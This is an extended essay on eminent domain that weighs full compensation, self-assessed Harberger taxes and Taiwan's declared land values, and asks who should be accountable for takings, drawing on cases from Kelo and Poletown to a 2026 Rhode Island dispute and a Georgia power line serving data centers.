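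Percentage bonuses also favor people with expensive houses. Lee (2016) treats the loss of autonomy separately from the loss of sentimental value and discusses the problem of compensating people unequally for lost autonomy. A 25 percent bonus pays $25,000 to the owner of a $100,000 house and $250,000 to the owner of a $1 million house, although both have lost the same right to refuse a sale. A flat sum would be fairer for that part of the loss. Any error in the appraisal also carries over to the bonus. A New Yorker who settled for half of market value would have received only 62.5 percent of market value even with a 25 percent bonus.

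### The objections to paying in full

The Supreme Court admits that paying market value can leave an owner worse off, but it calls the shortfall "part of the burden of common citizenship". *Fairness and Equity, or Judicial Bait and Switch* criticizes this position. It is hard to accept as it stands, because the burden is not shared the way taxes are, and Kelo's neighbors across town kept their homes.

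A more practical objection is that nobody can check what a home is worth to its owner. According to *Taking Compensation Private* (2006), this is the only reason courts keep to market value, which almost everyone considers inadequate. Litigants exaggerate even market value, which a court can check against sales records. In *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City*, Chang (2011) estimated the market value of 27 properties whose owners had gone to court, and every owner had claimed more than the estimate.

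This is a good reason not to rely on owners' testimony about how much their homes mean to them, but it does not apply to losses documented by invoices. A court can verify what an owner paid for movers or a lawyer about as easily as the price of a lot, and probably more easily. The difficulty of measuring losses therefore does not support WBI's case against the ranchers, whatever the Court decides about federal law.

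Economists worry instead that owners have no reason to avoid building in the path of a likely project if the government will pay for whatever it destroys. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro developed this argument in 1984. Suppose an owner can spend $100,000 on an extension that will be worth $110,000, but there is a 20 percent chance that the state will demolish the house for a road before anyone can use the extension. The extension is worth only $88,000 on average, so building it is wasteful. But an owner who will receive $110,000 either way, in value or in compensation, will still build it.

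The problem already exists under the market-value rule, which also pays for extensions. Full compensation would make it somewhat worse, because it would cover things that only the owner wants. Someone who spends $60,000 on a darkroom that adds $10,000 to the price of the house would get back the whole $60,000. One solution is to make the payment independent of what the owner builds. *Growth Under the Shadow of Expropriation* outlines a model in which the government chooses how far compensation responds to the owner's investment. But an owner who will get nothing for a new roof may let the old one leak for years while the city decides whether to take the house. Munch expected such neglect to be the main effect in Chicago, but noted that some owners might add "improvements" that appraisers valued above their market worth, or stage sales at inflated prices.

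The argument that compensation encourages overinvestment is serious for buildings but weak for attachment, because hardly anyone stays in a house for 40 years or makes friends on the street to get more money when the city condemns it.

Full compensation also restrains a condemning authority only if the authority, or whoever gets the land, has to pay it. In Poletown, doubling the payments to residents would have been fairer to them but made no difference to General Motors, which was paying a fixed $18,000 an acre.

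### Homes and wedding rings

All of these proposals assume that enough money would make the owner whole. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), Margaret Jane Radin argued that for some possessions it would not. Insurance money fully compensates a jeweler for a stolen wedding ring, because the jeweler held it only to sell. Someone who wore the ring could buy an identical one with the same money, but that would not make up for most of the loss. Radin called the jeweler's kind of property fungible and the wearer's personal, and thought a home was usually personal to the people living in it.

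Radin inferred that a government that respects persons should be more reluctant to take personal property, however much it pays. She observed that American law had developed no general limit of this kind, even for a family home. A property rule would let the owner refuse to sell. Another limit would let the state take the home only if it had a compelling reason and no less intrusive alternative.

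If Radin is right about even a few homes, the Kaldor–Hicks test has a problem, because no payment can compensate an owner who would not sell at any price. In Nadler and Diamond's first experiment, 9.4 percent of people said they would not. If that were true of owners generally, and each owner's willingness to sell were independent of the others', the chance that all ten owners on a block would sell at some price would be about 37 percent.

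The same experiment counts against the broader claim that homes have no money equivalent, because nine in ten people named a figure, including most of those whose family had owned the property for a century. Some of those who refused may have been asking for a very high price. But people who name a price for a voluntary sale may still find it worse to be forced to accept that price. When participants in the second experiment learned that the county would compel the sale, their average rating of how fair the move was fell from 4.47 to 2.60. The county also offered less than the developer had, so compulsion may not explain the whole drop.

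Compensation goes mostly to owners, which is awkward on Radin's view. If a tenant has lived in an apartment for 30 years and the landlord has never seen it, the apartment is personal to the tenant and fungible to the landlord, yet the landlord receives the market price. Most of the properties that Munch studied in Chicago were rented.

Giving a veto to every resident who is attached to their home would go too far, since one household could then stop a hospital. Radin's alternative would hold the state to a higher standard without giving anyone a veto. The state would need a compelling reason for the taking and no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. A road through the only mountain pass would probably meet that standard. New London would have had difficulty meeting it, because it moved a road to save a private club while insisting that it needed the house where Wilhelmina Dery was born.

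## Letting owners name their price: self-assessed taxes and forced sale

Courts award owners the market price largely because nobody can check what a home is worth to the person living in it. A self-assessed tax discourages owners from exaggerating that value. The owner declares a price, pays a yearly tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Declaring a higher price raises the tax but makes a forced sale less likely.

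The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the scheme at a conference in Santiago, Chile, in 1962. He wanted to help governments with little administrative capacity raise revenue, and having owners value their own property would spare officials from doing it. Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary, had suggested a version early in the twentieth century, and an older rule in some horse races lets anyone buy a competing horse at the price its owner set by entering it.

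Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, turned Harberger's tax into a general system of property. They argue that every owner has a small monopoly and can hold out for too high a price. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, this can block worthwhile sales of any kind of property, so Posner and Weyl would let buyers force the sale even of a used car. Someone who liked a parked car could scan its identification number with a phone, pay the listed price and drive away. Posner and Weyl would start with less surprising cases, such as radio spectrum and mining rights, and they call their discussion exploratory.

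### The price an owner would declare

Suppose an owner values a property at v and declares a price p. Let F(p) be the chance that even the keenest buyer values it at no more than p. With probability F(p), the owner keeps something worth v. With probability 1 − F(p), a buyer takes it and pays p. In both cases the owner owes a tax of t times p, so the owner expects to end up with

v + (p − v)(1 − F(p)) − tp.

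The middle term is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance of one. An owner who raises the price by a dollar from p = v receives an extra dollar if a sale happens, which has probability 1 − F(v), and pays t dollars more in tax. The higher price also makes a sale slightly less likely, but that costs the owner nothing, since selling at v brings no profit. The expected gain equals the extra tax exactly when t = 1 − F(v), so an owner declares the true value if the tax rate equals the chance that some buyer values the property more. If the rate is lower, the owner declares more than the property is worth to them, and if it is higher, they declare less.

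For example, suppose the owner values the property at 60, and the buyer who values it most is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100. The owner's best price is then 80 − 50t.

| Tax rate | Declared price | Chance of a sale | Tax paid | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 30% | 14 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 40% | 24 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 30 | 7.5 |

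With no tax, the owner refuses every buyer who values the property at between 60 and 80. At a tax rate of 0.4, the property sells whenever a buyer values it more than the owner does, and no rate can improve on that. At 0.6, the owner declares a price of only 50 to save tax, and sometimes loses the property to a buyer who values it less.

A rate of 0.2 achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, because the first buyers it lets in are those who value the property most. But the tax transfers much more money than it creates in value. At 0.4 the owner pays 24 for an improvement of 2. The same is true of the economy-wide estimates. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, calculate that a tax of 2.5 percent a year on all capital would add roughly 1 percent to national output, and Posner and Weyl report that a tax at that rate would transfer about a third of the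 value of using an asset to the public. How the government spends the revenue would therefore matter more to most people than the better use of property. Posner and Weyl suggest cutting other taxes, paying for public goods, or giving everyone a basic income.

The right rate also differs from owner to owner. At a rate of 0.4, an owner who values the property at 80 declares 70, and one who values it at 40 declares 50. Weyl and Zhang (2021), in *Depreciating Licenses*, acknowledge that any fixed rate will be too high for some owners and too low for others. It is too high for those who value their property most. These are the sincere holdouts whom eminent domain at market price also fails, and under either system they can lose a home to someone who values it less.

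### Less reason to improve the property

An owner who improves a property has to declare a higher price to keep it, and so pays more tax. Posner and Weyl give the example of an asset worth $100,000 that its owner could make worth $200,000, to herself and to any buyer, by spending $75,000. A 30 percent tax would take $30,000 of the added value, and she would not spend $75,000 to gain the remaining $70,000. At 10 percent she would keep $90,000 and make the improvement, but the lower rate would again let her declare a price above what the asset is worth to her.

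The effect is worse for improvements that take a long time to pay off, such as orchards, because the owner pays tax on them every year until then. For a closely related kind of license, Weyl and Zhang show that at a rate of t, an owner who expects a benefit in n years will invest as if only (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹ of it counted, apart from the usual discount for waiting. For a benefit ten years away, that fraction is 76 percent at a rate of 2.5 percent and 31 percent at a rate of 10 percent.

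The best rate is therefore a compromise. As a rule of thumb, Weyl and Zhang recommend half the rate at which similar assets change hands now, or about 2.5 percent a year for the assets they model. Posner and Weyl expect a rate of 5 to 10 percent for most assets. They think the government could charge more if it gave owners a tax deduction for improvements, and that it might one day measure those improvements with street photographs and sensors inside the house. But the government would then have to value property again, which Harberger's tax was meant to make unnecessary.

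Weyl and Zhang later replaced the declared price with an auction. The holder of a "depreciating license" loses a fixed share of it at regular intervals and has to buy that share back or sell the rest. Suppose the share is 10 percent. If the holder bids $400,000 and a newcomer bids $350,000, the holder keeps the license and pays the government $35,000. If the holder instead bids $300,000, the newcomer buys the license for $300,000, of which the holder gets $270,000 and the government $30,000. Holders have no reason to bid less than their true value under these rules, so a high rate cannot cause the mistake in the last row of the table. The design is meant for public resources such as fisheries, and *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses to Encourage Innovation and Investment* proposes it for a band of radio spectrum. It would be harsh for homeowners, who could lose their house and receive only part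 of the price.

### Taiwan's declared land values

The main evidence on how owners behave comes from Taiwan, which based its land policy on Sun's ideas (Lam and Tsui 1998, *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture*). Landowners declared a value for their land and paid tax on it, and only the government could force them to sell at that price.

Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied how the system worked from 1954 to 1977 and found that most owners declared less than the market value. The main reason was that the chance of condemnation was much lower than the tax rate. The formula above predicts this. With a 1.5 percent tax and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the land that year, for example, an owner who adds $10,000 to the declared value pays $150 more in tax and can expect only $10 more in compensation.

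Taiwan Today describes a statute that let the government either buy land at its declared value or tax it at its assessed value if the owner's declaration was at least 20 percent below the official assessment. An owner could then safely declare a little over 80 percent of the assessment, so the result still depended on the officials' valuation.

Taiwan is good evidence that owners weigh the tax against the risk of a sale, much as the theory assumes. It did not test Harberger's proposal, in which any buyer could take advantage of a low declaration. That would make underdeclaring much riskier, but it would also make every home less secure, and Taiwan's experience does not show how people would live with that. More recent designs for digital markets do not show this either. *Unihedge* (2021), for instance, applies the tax to a platform on which people trade predictions about the future value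 of an asset, so no one's home is at stake.

### What it would cost to stay

An ordinary property tax charges the owners of identical houses the same amount, but a self-assessed tax charges more to an owner who is more attached to the house. Suppose each house has a market price of $250,000 and the tax rate is 2.5 percent. An owner with no particular attachment might declare about $250,000 and pay about $6,250 a year. A neighbor who doesn't want to leave, and who values their house at $450,000 and declares that amount, pays $11,250 a year, which is $5,000 more.

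Posner and Weyl answer that strong attachments are uncommon and would become rarer if people stopped thinking of themselves as owners. They note that people can be train enthusiasts without owning trains. They also point out that an owner who loses a home under their system gets the declared price, which includes its subjective value, while an owner whose home is condemned gets only the market price.

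The compensation is an advantage, at least for owners who declare their full value. The claim about attachment is weaker. Most participants in Nadler and Diamond's first experiment wanted extra payment to leave even an imaginary house, and those who refused to sell at any price would have no honest figure to declare. Attachments might well fade if the law stopped protecting them, but people who value their attachments could reasonably see that as a further loss.

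Owners also differ in how much protection from a forced sale they can afford. A retired couple may value their home at $450,000 but have an income that barely covers the tax on half that amount. They would have to declare a price at which they do not want to sell.

Posner and Weyl reply that their tax would make it easier to become an owner. Buyers would pay less for a house that came with a large tax bill, so prices might fall to between a quarter and a half of their present level. If a 10 percent tax lowered prices by two thirds, the yearly bill would be a little over 3 percent of today's price, compared with about 6 percent for property tax and mortgage payments on a typical house now. Private insurers could pay the tax for people short of cash, in exchange for a share of the gains from any sale. Nearly 40 percent of American families rent and so have little security to lose.

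This is a fair reply on behalf of young renters. But the comparison with today's costs leaves out the smaller mortgage a new buyer would still need, and it does not help the retired couple, who may have paid off their mortgage years ago. If their house has a market price of $250,000 today, that price would fall to about $83,000, and they would owe more than $8,000 a year just to declare that much. The government could compensate them from the revenue, as Posner and Weyl say, though it would have to choose to do so. The insurance would work only for owners who accept some chance of having to sell, which the couple wanted to avoid.

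Owners would also have to work out what to declare, which takes effort. Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, argues that the tax penalizes owners for investing in knowledge of what their assets are worth. Posner and Weyl expect software to suggest figures and think small errors would do little harm. That is plausible for a refrigerator, which can be compared with many others like it. For a family home, however, the suggested figure would be close to the market price, which the scheme was supposed to improve on.

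### Neighbors and long-term plans

The scheme works well in the simple version of the ten-lot example. The builder can buy the site if the owners value their lots at $300,000 and declare roughly that, but gives up if they value the lots at $450,000 and declare that instead. No court has to work out which owners are bluffing. The blog post *Between Property and Liability* concludes that eminent domain would no longer be needed.

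That goes too far, because owners declare modest prices only while they think a sale is unlikely. Suppose a city announces an airport and an owner sees a 50 percent chance that it will buy the lot this year. At a tax rate of 2.5 percent, adding $10,000 to the price costs the owner $250 and brings in $5,000 on average, so holding out is profitable again. Posner and Weyl would let a prospective buyer freeze a price during an inspection for a fee of perhaps 1 percent. A private builder could freeze all ten prices before anyone knew of the project, but a government usually has to discuss an airport in public first, and owners would have raised their prices by then.

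The scheme can also lead to purchases that do more harm than good when neighbors depend on one another. Fennell, in *Property Attachments*, imagines five friends who live side by side. One of them, B, values his house at $400,000 with his friends next door and at $100,000 without them. If a developer buys the other four houses, B keeps his home but loses $300,000 of its value without compensation. If each of the four neighbors had declared $400,000 and their land was worth $1.7 million to the developer, the developer would gain $100,000 from a purchase that cost B $300,000.

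Fennell notes that developers can already buy out some neighbors and leave the rest stranded, but owners find this harder to resist when none of them can refuse to sell. One solution she considers is to let B make the developer buy his house too, at $400,000. The developer would then have to pay $2 million and would go ahead only if all five lots were worth that much. Another is to allow purchases only in predefined blocks. Under either rule, somebody has to decide which houses belong together, so it is no longer enough for each owner to name a price.

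A home can also be worth more to someone who is sure of keeping it for a long time. Fennell's example is Alice, who wants to stay for 13 years, until her five-year-old finishes high school. She can declare a price that reflects all those years, pay tax on it, and still lose the house halfway through. Posner and Weyl compare owners under their system to tenants, but Fennell objects that a tenant with a lease is safer, since the landlord cannot end it early. Posner and Weyl suggest letting owners reserve a year or two in advance, so that any buyer would have to wait until the period ends. That would give Alice about as much security as an ordinary lease, but much less than she wants.

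*Taxation and Valuation* outlines a less drastic version for commercial property only. The owner posts a price and pays 2 percent of it a year in tax, and each year there is a 2.5 percent chance that the tax authority will auction the right to buy at that price. An owner would face an auction about once in 40 years, so most firms could plan for many years without interruption. Because the two rates are close, the owner still has a reason to post an accurate price.

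### The richest buyer

All of these calculations measure value by what people will pay, and that depends on how much money they have. Suppose a family with a modest income can afford to declare only $300,000 for a house that has been the center of its life for decades. A wealthy buyer who wants a place to stay twice a year pays the $300,000, and would have paid $310,000. By the scheme's measure, the sale has moved the house to a better use and created a surplus of $10,000. Apart from money, the family may have lost far more than the buyer gained.

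Posner and Weyl consider a narrower worry, that rich people could torment an enemy by buying up treasured possessions such as jewelry. They answer that the tax on things people seldom sell would be very low, so owners could protect them cheaply by setting a high price, and would be fully compensated if they lost one. This is a reasonable defense against a single spiteful buyer, but it works less well against ordinary differences in wealth, because the tax on a house would have to be high enough to discourage owners from setting high prices. A basic income paid from the revenue would narrow the gap somewhat, but a poor family still could not outbid a billionaire for its own home.

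Hawaii's land reform limited each household to one lot, but Posner and Weyl's proposal sets no limit on how much one buyer may acquire. Someone with enough money could buy every lot on an island. The new owner would have to declare prices too, and the former owners could in principle buy their lots back. But the proposal would let owners list several things as one item, which makes sense for a pair of shoes. If the new owner listed the island as one item and could afford the tax, only someone about as rich could buy any part of it.

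### A forced sale with no public purpose

Under a self-assessed tax, the Gateway racetrack could have got the recycler's land without a public agency or the approval of judges. The recycler, which had refused $1 million, might have declared a price of $2 million and paid $50,000 a year in tax at a rate of 2.5 percent. Gateway would then have paid the $2 million or built a garage on its own land.

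This would have settled whether the land was worth more as parking or as a future landfill, which the Illinois court had no means of determining. It would also have made the public's interest irrelevant, since the sale would go through even if the new use benefited only the buyer. American courts forbid taking property from A simply to benefit B, but here that would be the normal transaction, and B would decide when it happened. Weyl and Zhang assume in their model that who holds the resource doesn't affect anyone else, and suggest that an administrator could subsidize or tax bids when it does. Someone would then have to judge which uses are good for the public, much as courts and legislatures try to do now.

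Posner and Weyl think people should not care whether the government or a private buyer takes their property. They are right if the owner loses only money and the price covers the loss. But the classic defenses of eminent domain appeal to a state's authority over its own members and its duties toward them, and a private buyer has neither. The closest thing to such a defense here is the old theory that the community originally owned everything. Posner and Weyl describe owners as something like lessees from society, whose lease ends when someone appears who values the property more. On that view, the buyer then takes over the lease. Someone who bought a house outright before the tax existed could reply that they never agreed to such a lease.

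Choosing the price also doesn't show that the owner consents to the sale, because the law requires owners to name a price and taxes them on any figure high enough to keep buyers away. The owner in the example who valued the property at 80 and declared 70 would be acting sensibly, but would still lose property they wanted to keep if someone bought it at that price.

Self-assessment can be used without letting every buyer force a sale. *Taking Compensation Private* proposes letting owners set the price only of property that the government has already designated for condemnation, so a taking would still require a public use. But owners would then know that a sale was likely, and each dollar they added to the price could bring them nearly a dollar more. A yearly tax of a few percent would not deter them from overstating the price, so the penalty for doing so would have to be much larger.

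## Who may decide: the accountability of the condemning authority

A self-assessed tax lets any buyer force a sale, but under eminent domain somebody has to decide that a taking would serve the public. In *Kelo*, the U.S. Supreme Court left most of that decision to state and local governments. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Elected officials know what their community needs better than judges do.
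2. They answer to all the voters, including the people whose property they take.
3. Voters can replace officials who misuse the power.

If all this is true, judges have little to add, because a council that takes too much property will lose votes at the next election, while federal judges have life tenure even if they wrongly block a hospital.

Local knowledge is a good reason to let a council decide whether the town needs a second fire station, but a weaker reason to accept whatever it says about a particular house. According to Bullock and Berliner, no two witnesses at the New London trial agreed on the meaning of "park support", the planned use for Kelo's lot. The city's side also admitted that some of the homes could stay if the city gave up a strip of grass. A judge can see, without knowing New London well, that nobody can explain why a house must be taken.

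Officials answer to the owners through elections, but this may not help the owners much. In an election, as in a vote among neighbors on whether to sell, a majority that gains a little can outvote a few owners who lose a lot. Suppose a taking saves each of 10,000 households $20 and costs nine owners $50,000 each. The town is $250,000 worse off, yet nearly every household gains. In New London, the nine owners who refused to sell were far too few to swing an election. The mayor was the only council member to take the residents' side, and police carried the mayor away from a protest.

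A small group can also win at the majority's expense. A developer who stands to make $1 million from a project has a reason to hire lobbyists, while taxpayers who each lose $20 may never hear of it.

Elections can also come too late to undo a taking. The New London Development Corporation tore down each house in Fort Trumbull as soon as it acquired it, so a new council could not have restored the neighborhood. The fear of losing an election can still restrain officials beforehand, and it may be why New York City almost stopped taking property for economic development after *Kelo*. But nobody had elected the New London corporation. Its president, Claire Gaudiani, who also ran a local college, said that things work in America because "somebody left skin on the sidewalk". Voters could not remove her, though the council could have withdrawn the power it had delegated to the corporation.

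### The club that New London spared

The Italian Dramatic Club, the private men's club in Fort Trumbull that planners moved a road to save, had better access to officials. Connecticut's governor was a patron, and a former justice of the state supreme court was a member. In February 1998, almost two years before the city adopted its plan, Jay Levin, a lawyer associated with the development, wrote to assure the club's president that everyone in state government understood that the club was "not to be touched by anyone".

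The plan the city adopted in January 2000 nevertheless put an office building and a road on the club's land. That June the club's leaders made their case at a meeting, and a few days later a Pfizer executive who had attended spoke to the governor about the club. In October the corporation voted to condemn every property it had not yet bought, except the club's.

The corporation told a state agency that the club would face the new road and be level with it, and that the club stood at the corner of a parcel, where it would obstruct less. Bullock and Berliner answer that planners had adjusted the road's grade to suit the club, and that many houses would lack street frontage only because the corporation planned to demolish their street. They add that several houses stood just as near a corner. An engineer who had worked for the city testified that the decision was "a matter of choices" and could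 have gone either way.

This account comes from the losing side's lawyers, and the trial court did not admit Levin's affidavit into evidence. But the corporation's executive director testified that it knew as early as 1998 that taking the club would have "political ramifications".

The club did nothing wrong by asking officials to move a road. It used the political process much as the argument for deference expects owners to, and it succeeded because officials wanted its support. The homeowners came close to a similar arrangement after the trial, when the two sides discussed moving the four houses from the office parcel to land next to Kelo's. The talks failed because the corporation would not give up its power to condemn the houses again after the move.

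### Who loses property

Urban renewal displaced an estimated 177,000 families and 66,000 individuals between 1949 and 1963, according to *Victimizing the Vulnerable* (Carpenter and Ross 2007). Carpenter and Ross report that 78 percent of the roughly 118,000 families whose race is known were nonwhite. Justice Thomas put the share at 63 percent for the same years, but either figure is several times the nonwhite share of the US population at the time. Builders put up only 48,000 new homes in the cleared areas, and 20,000 of them were low-cost.

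To find out whether the pattern had continued, Carpenter and Ross used the 2000 census to compare 184 areas with their surrounding communities. Cities had designated these areas for private development and could use eminent domain there.

| | Project areas | Surrounding communities |
|---|---|---|
| Minority residents | 58% | 45% |
| Residents in poverty | 25% | 16% |
| No high school diploma | 34% | 24% |
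| Renters | 58% | 45% |
| Median income | $18,936 | $23,113 |

Carpenter and Ross worked for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Kelo, and chose the areas from its database. Of the 348 projects in the database that included homes, they used those for which they could find a map. Their figures describe everyone living in an area where a city had used or authorized eminent domain, so they do not show who lost a home. Nineteen of the areas were white and middle-class.

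Carpenter and Ross add that the data do not imply that officials deliberately targeted poor or minority residents. An unprejudiced planner who followed the blight laws and looked for cheap land could produce the same figures. Either explanation weakens the argument for deference, which relies on people's ability to defend themselves politically, because the residents of these areas are probably less able to do so than their neighbors.

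The property scholar J. Peter Byrne testified at a hearing that worries about racial harm from present-day redevelopment are "seriously misplaced". Byrne considers eminent domain invaluable for keeping cities competitive and livable where ownership is fragmented and many minority residents live. Byrne's view would also explain the table, since a city that wanted to help poor neighborhoods would have to start projects in them. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what happened to people afterward.

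In *Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality*, Chen and Yeh (2016) used the random assignment of judges in federal appeals courts to study the effects of takings precedents. In 134 cases about physical takings, Republican judges who had been federal prosecutors were 18 percentage points more likely than others to uphold the taking, and Democratic judges from racial minorities were 20 points more likely to strike it down. Chance therefore partly determined whether a region got a precedent favoring governments or owners, and Chen and Yeh compared the outcomes that followed.

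Economic growth was about 1.1 percentage points a year higher over the four years after a ruling for the government than after a ruling for the owner. But the employment gap between white and minority residents widened by roughly 2 points, and minority residents became more likely to move within their county and to live in public housing. The regions did not differ significantly in growth before the rulings, as one would expect if judges were assigned at random.

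The growth estimate is surprisingly large. An appeals court covers several states, and most disputes over takings go to state courts, so it is hard to believe that one precedent typically adds a full point to growth across the region. The study also found that, for federally funded transportation projects, states took about 12 percent more parcels from businesses but 7 percent fewer from residents after rulings for the government. Chen and Yeh suggest that minority workers may have lost jobs when their employers had to move, but the figures do not establish this.

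Even so, the study is better evidence on who loses than a comparison of neighborhoods, because the neighborhoods were not chosen at random. It also suggests that Byrne and Thomas could both be right, because takings may make a region richer while minority residents fall further behind.

### How officials avoid a fight

Most takings never reach a judge, and officials have good reasons to avoid the ones that would cause trouble. Garnett gives evidence of this in *Nicole Garnett, Guest-Blogging About Eminent Domain*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. When Chicago built its expressways in the 1950s, it demolished only five Catholic churches and spared some 400 others. One planned route ran through St. Stanislaus Kostka, a parish that by its own account had 40,000 members. Polish Catholics organized, the cardinal went to the governor, and the planners rerouted the road around the church.

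Garnett grants Somin's objection that the church had political power, but argues that strong attachment also makes people fight harder. That is a reason to let a council decide rather than a court, since a council can see how many people turn up to defend a place, while a court cannot measure what it means to them. But this signal is strongest for places that already have an organization behind them, and Garnett concedes that a house may not give people the same reason to rally.

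Officials can also pay more than the law requires. Around 2000, the vehicle maker AM General needed 52 parcels in a blue-collar neighborhood near South Bend, Indiana, for a factory to build the Hummer H2. It bought seven for an average of 141 percent of their appraised value, and the county agreed to acquire the rest, by eminent domain if necessary. After residents objected to its first legal steps, the county allowed more time for bargaining and bought every remaining parcel by agreement. Those sellers received an average of 157 percent of appraised value, largely because the county chose to follow federal relocation rules that it did not think applied. One owner received $56,000 for a house plus $85,500 toward a replacement.

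Garnett warns against generalizing from South Bend, and owners who know that the county can condemn their land are not bargaining freely. But the case shows that a government under some political pressure can treat owners far better than the Constitution requires. In a 1995 federal study of relocation, nearly 90 percent of the homeowners surveyed said they had been able to upgrade their housing significantly. Businesses did worse. In a survey of 224 businesses, almost all thought the $10,000 limit on payments for re-establishing a business was too low.

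However, Garnett argues that generous payments may weaken resistance to questionable projects. Owners have the most reason to examine a bad plan. If the county pays them enough to leave quietly, taxpayers pay more for a project that its best-informed critics no longer challenge.

### A town without the state's permission

In December 2024 the mayor of Johnston, Rhode Island, promised to use "all the power of government" to stop a family from building more than 200 apartments, many of them for people with low or moderate incomes. The town's plan had long listed the family's 31 acres as suitable for such housing. State law made it hard for the town to block the project through zoning, according to the family's lawyers in *town has not been delegated eminent domain power* (2026). Eight weeks after the mayor's statement, the council resolved to take the land for a new town hall and new police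 and fire headquarters.

The town recorded itself as the owner in March 2025, and two days later a state court let it deposit $775,000 as compensation. The family says it received no notice of the court hearing. The same day, the town's lawyer told the family to remove its belongings or face enforcement for trespassing.

A federal court voided the taking in July 2026. In *SCLS Realty, LLC v. Town of Johnston*, Judge Melissa DuBose (2026) explained that eminent domain belongs to the state and that a town has only as much of it as the legislature grants. A valid grant must also pledge public credit to pay the owner and give the owner a definite way to collect. The town relied on one sentence in its charter saying it could acquire property by "condemnation" for public use. The legislature ratified the charter in 1963, but the sentence did not name a fund, pledge credit or provide a remedy.

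The decision does not bar Johnston from all condemnations. Both sides agreed that the town could condemn land, and the family's lawyers said that other state laws offered valid ways to take this property. DuBose did not decide whether the municipal campus was a pretext, though she called the town's opposition to low-income housing "apparent". That question could matter if the town tries again. Bullock and Berliner note that federal courts disagree about whether a false public purpose is unlawful only when it hides a favor to a private party, and Johnston was not obviously favoring anyone.

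In November, The Providence Focal's *Johnston Voters Rejected Eminent Domain* (2026) reported that the town's voters had turned down a charter amendment to make takings easier and that officials were looking for another legal route.

But even a council that faithfully represented Johnston's residents would not represent the people who hoped to move into the apartments, most of whom may live and vote elsewhere. The state legislature represents both groups, so requiring a clear grant of authority from the legislature gives the outsiders' representatives some control over the town.

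A court that examines motives can compare a town's explanation with its earlier conduct. Massachusetts's highest court did so in September 2026, when it unanimously let the town of Nahant take land from Northeastern University. The court found no bad faith because the town had already shown an interest in preserving the area (Smith, *SJC says Nahant can take Northeastern University land*, 2026). Johnston would have more difficulty passing that test because its earlier plan called for the housing it was trying to stop.

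A body can represent the people a taking affects without being elected. In Boston, the Dudley Street Neighborhood Initiative, a nonprofit, put eminent domain in a low-income area under community control. Loyola University Chicago's *Community Uprooted* describes residents' control as a way to avoid gentrification. New London's development corporation was also a nonprofit, but the people of Fort Trumbull did not control it.

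### Companies that can condemn

Legislatures also give the power of eminent domain to private companies, whose managers answer to shareholders. Since 1947, a gas company has been able to condemn land for a pipeline once a federal commission certifies that the public needs the pipeline. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), a company with such a certificate sued to take land for a 116-mile line, including parcels in which New Jersey held an interest, although private parties usually cannot sue a state without its consent.

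The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the states had consented to federal eminent domain when they joined the Union, and that Congress could pass the power on to a private company. Justice Barrett, in dissent, accepted that the United States could sue for the land itself but denied that Congress could let a company do so. The difference affects accountability because a public official must decide to sue when a federal agency condemns state land. Under the majority's rule, the company chooses whom to sue once officials have approved the project.

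A few months after winning its case, PennEast abandoned the pipeline because it still lacked environmental permits from New Jersey. The state could withhold those permits even though it could not refuse to give up its land. Homeowners on the route had no such power to block construction.

Electricity companies have similar powers, and the growth of artificial intelligence has given them a reason to use those powers. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home to help power AI* reported in July 2026 that Georgia Power is planning a transmission line that will require more than 300 parcels, some of them residential. The company expects 70 to 80 percent of the line's power to help serve data centers and the rest to meet growing demand from homes and other businesses. Some owners say they must either sell their homes or have them taken.

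The public that the power line serves could be seen as everyone who uses electricity or as a few technology companies. The traditional view favors the utility because, like a railroad, it must serve all customers in its territory, including data centers. The line would also pass the test that Louisiana's supreme court applied to the gas port, which failed because only one company would have used it.

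The answer depends on what the company would have built without the data centers, not on the percentages. If growing demand from homes and shops would have required a line across the same 300 parcels, the owners would have lost the land anyway, and the data centers affect only how much power the line carries. If the existing lines could have met that demand, the owners are giving up land for the data centers, and the benefit to everyone else is a by-product.

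Whether a taking is necessary depends on how the project is defined, as it did in Poletown. A utility that treats the data centers' location as settled can show that it needs each parcel, but a data center can often go somewhere else, perhaps closer to a power plant. To test the utility's claim, a regulator would have to consider other locations for the data centers as well as other routes for the line.

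The argument that data centers serve everyone who uses the services they run is too broad, since a car factory likewise serves everyone who buys a car.

Georgians elect the commissioners who regulate the company's rates, so the public has some control over the company. But that control mainly protects customers, most of whom want cheap, reliable power and do not live in the path of the line. The 300 owners are therefore in the same position as the nine in New London.

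### After the land changes hands

Accountability before a taking concerns whether the right people approved it and whether the owners had a fair chance to object, while accountability afterward concerns whether the new holder delivers the benefit that justified it. A utility may have little accountability before a taking but much more afterward, since regulators can require it to keep supplying power for decades. Detroit's elected council approved the Poletown project, but after the sale nobody could make General Motors hire anyone. Michigan's *Hathcock* decision made continuing public oversight one way to justify a transfer to a private company, but such oversight cannot correct an unfair decision to take the land.

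Promises are hard to enforce once construction has begun. In 2008 a federal appeals court allowed New York to take land in Brooklyn for a basketball arena and housing. According to Chen and Yeh, the developer paid at least $500,000 to community groups that supported the project. The arena opened in 2012, and the developer promised thousands of apartments by 2025. In June 2026 the Independent Institute reported that affordable housing in the project was still unbuilt. By then the arena was built and the former owners had left, so nobody could credibly threaten to undo the deal.

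A government has more leverage if it keeps title to the land. The county near South Bend leases its land to AM General rather than selling it, so it could in principle make the lease depend on how the company uses the site. But a county that depends on a factory's jobs may be reluctant to evict the company.

One of the reforms that followed *Kelo* gives former owners the right to buy back unused land, a remedy that does not depend on officials' willingness to act. The right is worth less if the house is gone. The Cristofaro family of New London lost one home to an earlier project that was never carried out and another to the Fort Trumbull plan. A right to repurchase would have let them recover only an empty lot.

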